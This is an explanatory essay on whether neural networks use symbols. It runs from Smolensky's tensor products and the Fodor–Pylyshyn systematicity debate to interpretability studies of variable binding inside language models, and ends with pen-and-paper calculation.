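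Multiplying the matrix by the vector (1, −0.75) avoids the error in this example. This vector has a product of 1 with the lover's role and 0 with the other role, so the result is exactly (1, 1). Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a mixture of the others. But three roles can't all meet this condition in two dimensions, so a network that fits many roles into few dimensions will have some interference.

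Tensor products can also represent sentences within sentences, by binding a whole matrix to a further role, such as what Bill believes. This can solve Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem with two couples, because each couple can have its own clause. But each level of embedding multiplies the number of units needed by the number of role dimensions. If each person's vector has 100 numbers and there are three role dimensions, a simple sentence needs 300 units, and one with five levels of roles needs 24,300. Later methods, such as Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, compress the result back to the size of a single vector, but the parts can then generally be recovered only approximately.

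### Whether the parts of such a pattern cause anything

Fodor and Pylyshyn required the parts of a pattern and their arrangement to cause behaviour, as the physical counterparts of symbols do in a classical system. Being able to describe the pattern as having parts was not enough. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that tensor products fail this test. A computer that stores "John loves Mary" has a token of "John" in its memory, but Smolensky's network has only four units with the values 1, 1, 1 and −1. The matrix for John as lover is a term in a sum that the theorist writes down, and Fodor and McLaughlin held that something not actually present in the network cannot cause anything.

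The same sum can usually be divided in more than one way, which doesn't help Smolensky's case. For example, binding (1, 0) to the role (1, 1) and (0, 1) to the role (1, −1) also gives [1 1; 1 −1]. Neither of these fillers is John or Mary, and the four numbers don't favour one division over the other.

One reply is that the parts need not be literally present if the network can reliably combine them and take them apart again. The philosopher Tim van Gelder called this *functional* compositionality. Jordan Pollack trained networks to compress strings of words into vectors, from which they could recreate the strings or turn "Mary loved John" into "John loved Mary". David Chalmers trained another network to convert the compressed vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive form, without unpacking the words. It could do this even for new sentences with embedded clauses.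 The structure of the sentence therefore affected the output even though the vector contained no separate tokens of the words.

The four-unit example shows how this can happen. Suppose a later unit has a threshold of 1 and the weights [1 0; −1 0], which match the pattern for Mary as lover. For "Mary loves John", its net input is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so it fires. For "John loves Mary", the net input is 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't. Changing who is loved has no effect on this unit. Its weights also select one way of dividing the sum, because the unit responds to who fills the lover's role and not to the parts that other divisions would give.

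We can test this by intervention. If we subtract the pattern for John as lover from "John loves Mary" and add the pattern for Mary as lover, the result is [1 1; −1 −1], which represents Mary loving herself, and the unit fires. Researchers have since used similar interventions to find binding mechanisms in trained language models. If changing a part has the effect we would expect from its role in the sentence, the explanation seems to lack only a separate location for each part, though Fodor and McLaughlin could still insist that only the four activity levels have causal effects.

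Their other objection, that networks can be forced to behave systematically but don't do so naturally, is harder to answer. Smolensky's design explains why a network that can represent John loving Mary can also represent Mary loving John, but nothing about networks in general requires this design. Aizawa's objection shows that symbol systems need similar extra assumptions. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) says that it had generally been unclear whether the models offered as answers met the challenge. A network that learns such structure from ordinary data would be stronger evidence than one with the structure built in.

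### A symbol system built out of units

The clearest example of implementation predates the argument. Touretzky and Hinton (1985), in *Symbols Among the Neurons*, described a neural network that worked as a production system, applying if-then rules. They wanted to answer the criticism that networks weren't powerful enough for symbolic reasoning. Their first version had no variables in its rules. Touretzky and Hinton (1988), in *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, gave a fuller account of a version that did:

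if (x A B) and (x C D), then add (G x P) and delete (x R x)

The system's facts are triples of letters from a 25-letter alphabet. If its working memory contains (F A B) and (F C D), F can replace x in both conditions. The system then adds (G F P) and deletes (F R F). It shouldn't apply the rule to (F A B) and (G C D), because x would have to stand for two different letters.

There are 25³ = 15,625 possible triples of letters, but working memory has only 2,000 units. Each unit has a set of six letters for each of the three positions, and responds to the 6³ = 216 triples that can be formed from those sets. On average, 28 units respond to a given triple, and the network stores the triple by switching them all on. Two unrelated triples share less than one unit on average.

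| Part of the network | Units | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2,000 | Store the current triples |
| Two clause spaces | 4,000 | Pick out one triple for each condition |
| Bind space | 333 | Vote on which letter x stands for |
| Rule space, with six rules | 240 | Vote on which rule to apply |

The network chooses a rule by settling, as in the four-unit example with two rival clusters. Units for a rule support the triples it needs, and units for a letter support triples that begin with that letter. These units all get full support only when two stored triples match the same rule with the same letter, which should be the state of lowest energy. Touretzky and Hinton's first design, a Hopfield network, often got stuck in partial matches on difficult problems, so they added noise and lowered it in stages. After settling, the network raises its units' thresholds to switch off any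 remaining partial match.

With six rules, the network ran overnight and applied them more than 1,000 times without an error. Each match took about 90 seconds on a computer of the time, partly because the program also updated a display. The largest version had 17 rules. An ordinary program could do the same with a few lines of code in a fraction of a second. Touretzky and Hinton acknowledged that critics could call their network merely an inefficient implementation of a very simple production system.

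The design was also restricted to rules with two conditions and a single variable in the first position, and the researchers assumed that only one match was correct at a time. They set the weights by calculation and trial and error rather than training. In one difficult case, a stored triple satisfied a condition shared by four rules, none of which could fully match. Their combined support for this triple could keep the network from finding the one rule that did match.

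The network gained tolerance of damage, since no fact or rule depended on any single unit. Its memory also degraded gradually. It could hold about 20 random triples before some triple that wasn't stored had 75% of its units active. With very similar triples, such as (F A A) and (F A B), this happened after only about five.

Even here, the rules weren't fully distributed. Two rules with similar conditions may have opposite effects, one adding a triple and the other deleting it. If they shared most of their units, those units would both excite and inhibit the same units in working memory. Touretzky and Hinton therefore gave each rule 40 units of its own. The overlap that lets a network generalize from cats to dogs would have prevented these rules from working.

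The system shows that distributed patterns can support variable binding, but it isn't an alternative to symbols, because the designers built in the rules and the variable. Touretzky later rearranged its components into BoltzCONS, which could represent stacks and trees as sets of triples. Phrases within phrases need this kind of structure. In *Issues in Symbol Processing*, Touretzky (1987) cited such work as a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that distributed networks can't build new structures from existing ones.

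### Replacement, implementation or approximation

Touretzky describes three views of how networks relate to symbols, using a division from Steven Pinker and Alan Prince. *Implementational* connectionists study how networks can carry out ordinary symbol processing. *Eliminative* connectionists want to replace the symbolic description with a different one. *Revisionist* connectionists keep a symbolic level but expect work on networks to change our ideas about it.

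He doubted that neural networks could replace explicit symbols. A thermostat can be described by the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the furnace", or as a single unit that compares two numbers. The second description works because the task is too simple to need symbols, so it doesn't show that symbols are an illusion. He thought the tasks of most 1980s networks, which classified patterns or turned one pattern into another, were also too simple to need them. If John enters a restaurant where Mary is a waitress, people know that she will bring the menu and he will read it. To draw such conclusions about people it has never encountered, a network needs something equivalent to variables.

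Language models handle examples like this easily, so networks no longer have the limitation that Touretzky saw in 1987. But this doesn't show that replacement is correct, because training may have produced variables inside the models. Touretzky explained why we can't assume either answer. Engineers design a computer's circuits to carry out a set of instructions, so those instructions fully describe what it computes. Training only requires a network to reduce its errors, so an exact symbolic description of the network may not exist.

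The central idea of Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) is that a symbolic description of a network can exist but be inexact. On his view, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and its behaviour can look as if it follows hard rules. The rules are useful for describing what the network can do, but they don't produce its behaviour, so its performance will typically deviate from them. He proposed a different account for deliberate rule-following. He also thought it far from clear at the time whether networks had enough computational power for high-level thought.

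The tensor product with overlapping roles shows the difference between implementation and approximation. In the symbolic description, the lover is John, but the network recovers John plus 0.6 of Mary. If a clean-up step always removes the Mary component, the symbolic description predicts the output perfectly and the network implements it. If that component sometimes affects the output, the network only approximates the symbolic description, and we need the numbers to explain which errors occur and when.

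Touretzky and Hinton's network had some of this inexactness too. After it had stored several similar triples, its memory no longer showed whether another one like them had also been stored, and this error can't be predicted from the production rules. Touretzky and Hinton took the limits of human short-term memory as a sign that it may also use distributed representations. A defender of symbols can attribute such errors to limits of the hardware, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did with sentences that people can't follow. The disagreement is then partly about whether a theory of thought should explain characteristic mistakes as well as abilities.

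### Tests of systematic generalisation

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether recurrent networks could use a familiar word in new combinations by training them to turn commands into sequences of actions. The training data had many commands such as "walk twice" and "look twice", but "jump" appeared only on its own. At best, the networks got about 1% of new commands containing "jump" right, although people easily understand "jump twice" once they know both words.

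Lake and Baroni reported a much better result in 2023. They taught 25 people an artificial language from 14 examples. Some of its made-up words stood for coloured circles, and others stood for operations such as repeating the previous colour three times. The participants gave the right sequence of circles for 80.7% of new instructions. A small transformer got 82.4% right when its answers were sampled from its output probabilities. The researchers had first trained it on 100,000 similar tasks, each of which gave the words different meanings, so it had to work out the meanings from the examples. They also included typical human mistakes in its training, which is one reason its accuracy was so close to the participants'.

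The same training method reduced errors to 0.22% or less on three tests with the action commands, including the one with "jump". On a test of translating English sentences into logical form, the error rate was 0.87% when familiar words appeared in new roles, but 100% for three types of new sentence structure. It was also 100% for action commands that required longer action sequences than any in training. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, the transformer had become systematic but not productive. An ordinary transformer architecture was enough for systematicity, although Fodor and McLaughlin could say that the researchers had forced it to be systematic through their choice of tasks.

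A different method had already handled longer sequences. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google prompted a language model to break each command into shorter ones, solve them in order, and write down the results. With 14 worked examples and no further training, the model got at least 99% of the long commands right, compared with 16% when it wrote out its reasoning in the usual way. Because the intermediate results were in the text, the model didn't have to represent the whole structure at once.

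A 2023 study by Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a failure that looks like a lack of systematicity. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. Yet models could usually reverse such a relationship when the prompt stated it, so they could represent it in both directions even if they could not always recall it in both. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns the ability to have a thought, so this failure of recall is not strictly a counterexample to systematicity.

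Results from 2025 suggest that the amount and variety of training matter as much as special designs. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues applied Lake and Baroni's method to puzzles that combine geometric transformations. A model with 5.7 million parameters did better on new combinations than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, which are much larger general models that have since been superseded. Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that standard networks could learn to handle new combinations if they were made larger and given more data, provided that training covered enough of the possible combinations. When the networks succeeded, a linear readout could recover the components of a task from their hidden activity. This is consistent with the networks having learned separate codes for the parts, but the readout alone doesn't establish that they use those codes to produce their answers.

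## Symbol-like mechanisms found inside trained networks

Since 2023, researchers have intervened on codes inside language models that behave like variables. Critics of connectionism had said that networks lacked variables. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the boldest claims, that Llama3-70B, an open language model from Meta, learned to process symbols in three stages without a built-in mechanism for doing so.

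### Three stages in Llama

The model sees two complete sequences of tokens and the start of a third:

iac ilege iac

ptest yi ptest

ks ixe

The right continuation is "ks", because the first two sequences have the form ABA. Other problems have the form ABB, as in "iac ilege ilege". The tokens are chosen at random, so associations between particular tokens don't help. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules. Llama gets 95% of the problems right.

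The proposed mechanism depends on how an attention head separates where it reads from what it copies. The head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position. The better the match, the more it copies of that position's *value*.

In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* act on the last token of each complete sequence. At the second "iac", the query matches the key of the first "iac". The value mostly carries the matching token's position in the sequence rather than its identity. The heads therefore produce a code for "same as the first token", which we can call A. They produce nearly the same code at the second "ptest".

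In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work at the end of the prompt, after "ks ixe". They attend to the last token of each complete sequence, which fills role A both times, and predict that A comes next. In the late layers, *retrieval heads* attend to the token that fills role A in the current sequence and copy it, which gives "ks".

### One token in two roles

To separate the code for a role from the code for a token, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one complete sequence each:

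Prompt 1: iac ilege iac, ks ixe

Prompt 2: ilege iac iac, ixe ks

In both prompts the complete sequence ends in "iac" and the right answer is "ks", but "iac" has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. The researchers patched a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the head carries only the token's identity, the answer should stay "ks". If it carries the role, the answer should change to the token in role B, which is "ixe" in the first prompt. That answer is wrong for both original prompts, so the patch can't produce it by copying the answer from the second prompt.

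The heads that shifted the model towards "ixe" were in the early and middle layers, at the positions the three-stage account predicts. A second comparison kept the rule and swapped the last two tokens, so the answer had the same role but was a different token. It identified a different set of heads in later layers, the retrieval heads.

The researchers then ablated heads of each type, starting with those that had the largest effects in the patching tests. For all three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads to get the same result. The ablations used only 20 prompts, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

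The symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The scores for the two kinds were almost uncorrelated (0.13). In an extended version of the study, Yang and colleagues also tested analogies between letter strings and between words, using 13 models from four families. They found the three stages in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, but the results for GPT-2 were ambiguous.

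### Training data and the flip rate

Llama's training data are too large and varied to show why these mechanisms developed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on a shorter version of the task, with one complete sequence followed by two tokens. Most of these networks used the 12-layer GPT-2 Small design.

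Their main measure is the *flip rate*. They first averaged the network's activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Then they took a new ABA prompt and changed the activity at its third token, in every layer at once:

new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average

For ABB prompts they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the opposite rule's answer. For "iac ilege iac ks ixe", that answer is "ixe" instead of "ks". The averages cover many tokens, so their difference should represent the role and very little about any particular token.

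| What varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

In the first row, networks trained on 200 examples couldn't solve new problems at all. In the second row, every network did well on new problems of the kind it was trained on. But when a token such as "iac" appears only in role A, a network can learn that association instead of comparing tokens. Li and Webb measured these flip rates on prompts that reversed the associations. With 100 tokens, the fully biased networks also gave wrong answers on such prompts, but networks with much larger vocabularies answered correctly at every level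 of bias.

The ten rules in the last row are five tokens long, such as ABABA and ABCBA, while the original two are three tokens long. The higher flip rate may therefore be partly due to longer or more complex patterns, and not only to the number of rules.

The flip rates for small vocabularies also depend on when they are measured. Li and Webb measured them when accuracy first reached 95%, but in these networks the flip rate rose sharply much later in training. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, while a two-layer network's was already 96%. The larger network learned the task sooner, apparently because it had enough capacity to use a statistical shortcut first. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which kind of solution a network has.

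The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that might have favoured symbols. One variant used the same vector for query, key and value, and another had separate weights for every position. Both reached a flip rate of 100%. A third replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small network and reached about 90%. A plain *multilayer perceptron*, which has layers of ordinary units and no attention, also reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to solve the task.

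### A mechanism or a function

Like Llama, the small transformers had symbol abstraction heads, but Li and Webb found that they applied the rule differently. At the last position, early layers hold the two tokens of the incomplete sequence in separate subspaces, one for each role. Later layers rotate these subspaces if the rule is ABA and leave them unchanged if it is ABB.

A simplified version has two slots, with "ks" in the first and "ixe" in the second, and an output layer that reads only the second slot. Under ABB the network outputs "ixe". Under ABA, it rotates the pair by 90°:

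(ks, ixe) → (−ixe, ks)

The second slot now holds "ks", so the same output layer gives the other answer. No head has to search the earlier text for the token in role A. Linear probes support this account. A probe trained on one rule and tested on the other detected the tokens' roles in the first five layers, but the right answer in the last five.

If "symbolic" refers to a mechanism, Llama and the small transformers share only its first stage. The multilayer perceptron can't have that stage because it has no attention heads, and Li and Webb say that how it works is an open question. But all these networks perform the same function. In each, some internal state represents a token's role, largely independently of which token it is, and changing that state changes the answer as the rules predict.

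The word "variable" may still fit, since programmers call *x* a variable whether the computer stores it in a register or in main memory. But the mechanism matters for predicting mistakes. A head that searches for a token may fail when the text contains many similar candidates, while a rotation may fail when the two subspaces overlap. We can't tell from a high flip rate which kind of failure to expect.

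### Binding IDs

Both ways of applying the rule require the network to link a role to the token that fills it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, had already found evidence for one such link. Their prompts say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair a *binding ID*, a vector that it adds to the activity at both of the pair's tokens:

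Alice + ID 0, France + ID 0, Bob + ID 1, Thailand + ID 1

When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country that has the same ID as Bob. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs from many prompts and used it to swap the two countries' IDs in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the people's IDs had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, since each person again had the same ID as the right country. Using random vectors instead of the estimated difference had almost no effect.

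Adding vectors works in a transformer because the model keeps a separate vector for each token. If it added all the word vectors into one, it couldn't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

Later studies have found a more complicated picture. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that models encode the order in which entities appear, and that changing this code changes which attribute they retrieve. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, then found that order is a reliable guide only in short lists. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question of who loves pie, a model could find Ann in three ways:

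- The *positional* mechanism looks in the second clause, because that is where "pie" was.
- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the clause that contains "pie".
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to "Ann" itself, which an earlier step has retrieved.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched activity from prompts in which the three mechanisms would give three different answers. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. There its signal was blurred and often pointed to neighbouring groups, while the other two mechanisms gave sharper signals. The three mechanisms also strengthened or weakened one another, depending on how close together their candidates were. This pattern appeared across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Even retrieving a name therefore involves adding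 up several sources of evidence.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies bindings that change. For example, box R contains a rabbit and box S contains a sock, someone swaps the contents, and the model has to say what box R contains now. The models seem to keep the original bindings and apply the swap only when they answer, by looking up box S instead of box R, whereas a program would normally update its record of both boxes. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

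### Invariance, indirection and exactness

We can use three criteria to test whether such a mechanism counts as a symbol. *Invariance* means that the code for a variable should stay the same whatever value the variable takes. *Indirection* means that the code should be able to refer to content stored elsewhere. *Exactness* means that a rule should give the same result every time its conditions are met.

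The mechanisms largely meet the first criterion. The same ID difference works for many names and countries, and Li and Webb's averages flip answers for tokens that weren't used to compute them. But the invariance is only partial. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of symbol abstraction heads across prompts and found that they grouped mainly by role. Outputs for the same token were also somewhat more alike, so the code for A carries some information about "iac".

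The evidence for indirection is stronger. Oh and Demberg took a source prompt whose answer was in the first sentence and copied only the attention pattern of a group of heads, which determines where they read, into the original prompt. This raised the score of "rabbit", which was in the original prompt's first sentence, by 6.79. When the source prompt had different objects in the same arrangement, copying the pattern raised the score of the source's answer, "egg", by only 0.26. The heads therefore carried an address, and the model read whatever was stored there.

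Gur-Arieh and colleagues did a similar test with a pointer to a word that wasn't in the new prompt, such as a pointer to "cod" when the prompt mentions only ale, jam and tea. After the patch, the model didn't answer "cod", presumably because the prompt didn't contain the word for it to retrieve. When they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, it did answer "cod". *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on short programs learned an equivalent of computer memory, with heads that carry the values of variables from one position to another.

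Transformers have some built-in indirection because their queries and keys are separate from their values. Li and Webb's other networks show that this separation isn't needed for a high flip rate. But the flip rate tests invariance, so it doesn't show whether those networks use pointers.

None of the mechanisms is exact. An attention head divides its weight among all the available tokens, so it never reads only one. If the right token's score is 5 higher than each of its rivals', its share of the weight is

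e⁵ / (e⁵ + number of rivals)

This is 89% with 19 rivals and 43% with 199, although even then the right token gets far more weight than any single rival. A later step that picks the strongest candidate would correct the error, but the margin for other disturbances shrinks as the list gets longer.

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) show that a binding can be present in a model without determining its answer. They gave 16 open models lists of eight pairs and trained linear probes to read the right answer from each model's activity. Two models made too few mistakes to analyse. When the other 14 answered wrongly, the probes still found the right answer about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice from the list. In a related test on eight models, whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers pushed the model's activity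 towards the probe's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight, by 17 percentage points on average, although the push also made some right answers wrong. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest got 98% of the original questions right, so these failures may be much rarer in stronger models.

### When the content affects the reasoning

If a code for a variable also contains information about the token that fills it, a model's reasoning could depend on what the argument is about. The argument "all mammals can fly, whales are mammals, so whales can fly" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the first premise is false. In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models, like people, judge the validity of such arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. Yang and colleagues suggest that such imperfectly abstract variables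 might explain these *content effects*, but didn't test this.

Familiar wording can affect a language model's accuracy even when the procedure is fixed. In a shift cipher, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whether the sentence is likely or unlikely. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the result was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In 2024 they found that o1-preview did much better, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% down to 47% depending on how likely the sentence was. Both models have been superseded, and the size of the effect may be quite different in the strongest models of 2026.

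More recent evidence comes from agents that use tools such as calendars and email. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that none of the models tested chose the wrong tool, but models from every family sometimes used the right tool on the wrong thing. An agent might, for example, email the wrong Alex or reschedule the wrong launch event. Some of the requests were ambiguous, though, so a wrong choice didn't always mean the model had confused two bindings.

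Content effects, which people also show, don't settle whether a system uses symbols. In Peter Wason's card task, people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule, and they do much better when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. If a content effect were enough to rule out symbols, it would rule them out for much of human reasoning. A defender of symbols could also say that the variables are abstract but a separate preference for familiar answers competes with them. To decide between these explanations for the cipher, researchers would have to remove the information about content from the variable and see whether the effect disappears.

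### Grown symbols or an observer's summary

On one reading of these results, the networks have developed symbols of their own. The patching tests support this, because a description in terms of roles correctly predicted an answer that was wrong for both original prompts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for it in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They fitted tensor products to the activation vectors of several small networks and seven language models, then replaced the original vectors with the fitted ones, which changed the models' behaviour little. Moving "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's made a model treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The method also worked for some combinations left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, which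 a list of word and role pairs would not have covered.

On the other reading, "symbol" is a label that researchers apply to a numerical process. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) argues that symbols describe the patterns of activity that make up thought but are not its building blocks. The experimental methods do not rule out this view. McCoy and colleagues' procedure learns the vectors for the roles, but researchers must choose the roles in advance. The experiments on random tokens also use tasks that favour an abstract solution, and Li and Webb's biased networks show that a network can learn to answer accurately without one. Yang and colleagues say that Llama more likely carries out an approximate version of their three stages.

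The second reading would be too strong if it called the symbolic description "merely" a summary, because a summary that correctly predicts the effects of new interventions has identified something in the network that affects its answers. The first reading is too strong if it means that the symbolic description can replace the numbers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by building two simple models to predict Gemma's output probabilities after their patches. The first model was an exact pointer to one position in the list. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.44 to Gemma's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match, which was slightly worse than assuming that every candidate was equally likely. The second model scored 0.95. It kept the lexical and reflexive pointers but gave each a variable weight, and it replaced the positional pointer with a bell curve spread over neighbouring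 positions.

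## Following rules deliberately, in the head and on paper

The variable-like codes inside trained networks are only approximate, yet a person with a pencil can multiply large numbers exactly and can use a new rule after hearing it once. In his 1988 article, Smolensky explained this by describing the mind as two virtual machines. A *virtual machine* is defined by the instructions it can follow, and it may run on a different kind of machine. The *conscious rule interpreter* follows instructions stated in language, one after another. The *intuitive processor* handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and expert judgement without following verbal rules.

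A physics student who recalls that energy is conserved and works through the equations is using the rule interpreter, while an expert who sees the answer at once is using the intuitive processor. Smolensky thought that verbal rules suit knowledge that a culture has to pass on, such as physics or the law. Many people can share such rules and check whether someone has applied them correctly, and even beginners can use them. An ordinary computer follows the same kind of instructions faster and more reliably than a person does, which is why symbolic programs had been good models of beginners.

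Traditional cognitive science assumed that experts apply similar rules unconsciously. Smolensky rejected this assumption because programs built on it were brittle, it had revealed almost nothing about the brain, and putting expert knowledge into rules seemed impractical in many fields. He offered his alternative as a hypothesis and said testing it would take at least a decade.

### Storing a rule as a pattern

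Smolensky's central claim is that the rule interpreter runs on the intuitive processor. Suppose an English speaker learns the rule "if a Chinese name begins with X, say 'sh'". A network that can process language turns the rule into a pattern of activity and stores it in its connections, like any other memory. When the person later reads the name Xu, the name matches the "if" part of the pattern and activates the rest, much as a few members of Hebb's cell assembly activate the others. The network's language ability then turns "say 'sh'" into an action. If the new situation matches another stored rule, the cycle repeats.

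Smolensky applied his theory to the pronunciation of Chinese names in his reply to a commentary by McCarthy. An English reader's intuitive processor is slow to settle on a pronunciation for unfamiliar spellings, which gives a memorized rule time to take effect. With practice, the weights change until the reader says the name before recalling the rule. Smolensky predicted that people would make many more mistakes if the rules changed the sounds of common letters, such as pronouncing T as D, presumably because the English habit would produce an answer first.

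On this account, people follow one instruction at a time because memory retrieves one rule at a time and has to keep it active while the language system acts on it. The retrieval itself is intuitive. Memory supplies the rule that fits best, even if none fits well, which makes recall flexible but could lead people to apply a rule where it doesn't belong.

Learning by practice takes longer than memorising a sentence because the new connections have to work alongside all the others. Smolensky's example is a child who says "went" correctly, then learns many regular verbs and starts saying "goed". The strong connections that add "-ed" override the ones that produced "went", which then need retuning.

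The scheme depends on a network that can process language, and Smolensky admitted that nobody could build one yet. In a commentary published with his article, the linguist Robert Freidin saw no reason to believe that anyone would succeed. Children learn which sentences are ungrammatical even though they don't normally hear such sentences, and he thought this required innate principles. Researchers have since built networks that process language. Language models write fluently and can often apply a new rule stated once in a prompt. But they are trained on far more language than a child hears, so their success doesn't settle how children learn.

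B. Chandrasekaran, Ashok Goel and Dean Allemang objected that Smolensky had treated two separate distinctions as one: the distinction between conscious and intuitive thought, and the distinction between symbols and networks. A symbolic program can use concepts that nobody is aware of, so experts' intuition may still rely on symbols even though they don't consciously follow rules. Smolensky agreed that the distinctions are independent and said he was arguing only against models whose symbols stand for conscious concepts.

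Another commentator, Michael Dyer, supports the objection with an example. Someone tells a Finn that all Finns are terrible at music, and the Finn replies, "What about Sibelius?" The reply takes no conscious calculation, but it requires finding a member of the group who lacks the stated property. Simple association would tend to bring up Finns who are terrible musicians. Intuition therefore also seems to need something like variables, which Smolensky hoped to provide with his tensor products.

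Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton compared the relationship between the two levels to entering a contract by signing one's name. The contract is real, even though making it consists of moving a pen. Smolensky replied that a signature has this effect only because people recognise it and act on it, and he couldn't see what would recognise the symbols inside a network. Symbols on paper don't have this problem, because the person who wrote them can read them.

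### Long multiplication as pattern recognition

Two years earlier, David Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton had made paper central to their account of formal reasoning. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a chapter of the 1986 volumes, they asked how people can do logic and mathematics if the brain settles into interpretations instead of applying logical operations. They answered that people turn a hard problem into a series of patterns they can recognise. We look at what is on the page, see what to write next, write it down and look again.

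Their example is 343 × 822, but 47 × 36 is enough to show the method.

| What is on the page | What the person recognises | What the person writes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 above 6 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 2, with a small 4 to carry |
| 4 and 6, with the carried 4 | 24 + 4 = 28 | 28, which completes 282 |
| An empty second row | The 3 stands for 30 | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | 7 × 3 = 21 | 1, with a small 2 to carry |
| 4 and 3, with the carried 2 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 14, which completes 1,410 |
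| 282 above 1,410 | Column sums of 2, 9, 6 and 1 | 1,692 |

Few people recognise the answer to 47 × 36 directly. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 such problems with two-digit numbers, while the written method needs only the 100 products of single digits, some simple sums and a layout. The same knowledge works for numbers of any length because the paper holds the intermediate results, such as 282 while the person works out 1,410. The layout also carries information, so leaving out the 0 in the second row gives the wrong answer, 282 + 141 = 423, even if the person has recognised every product correctly.

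Each digit written down also changes the network's input, so the network leaves its stable state and settles again. Rumelhart and colleagues guessed that settling takes a few tenths of a second and that each stable state lasts about half a second. Anything quicker would be essentially parallel, and a calculation that takes several seconds would be a series of such states.

They called this manipulation of marks "real symbol processing" and suspected that it is the main kind people can do. Written digits are fully explicit symbols, since a person can follow the procedure by recognising their shapes. But the account still requires structure inside the head. To use the carried 4 correctly, the network has to treat it as a carry and not as a digit of the answer. They also described their ideas as highly speculative and conceded that inventing a new notation may take a kind of abstract thought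 they hadn't explained.

### Imagined paper

People can also do 47 × 36 in their heads. Rumelhart and colleagues suggested that they do this by imagining the written symbols, which they learn to do by using real ones. A second network learns to predict how the world will look after an action. If its predictions replace the input from the eyes, the person can go through the steps without paper.

As a demonstration, they built two similar networks of about 67 units for playing noughts and crosses. One chose a move and the other predicted the opponent's reply. When each received the other's output, the networks could play an imaginary game. This shows that predictions can replace input in a setting as simple as noughts and crosses. Arithmetic requires more accurate imagination, because one misremembered digit makes the answer wrong.

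Better evidence comes from people who learn to calculate with a *mental abacus*, an imagined version of the bead frame they first practise on. In a 2012 study of children in India, Michael Frank and David Barner found that the imagined beads seemed to be stored in visual memory column by column. Doing a verbal task at the same time disrupted these experts' calculations relatively little, so imagined symbols don't have to be words. The children had learned the method on a physical abacus, as the 1986 chapter would predict.

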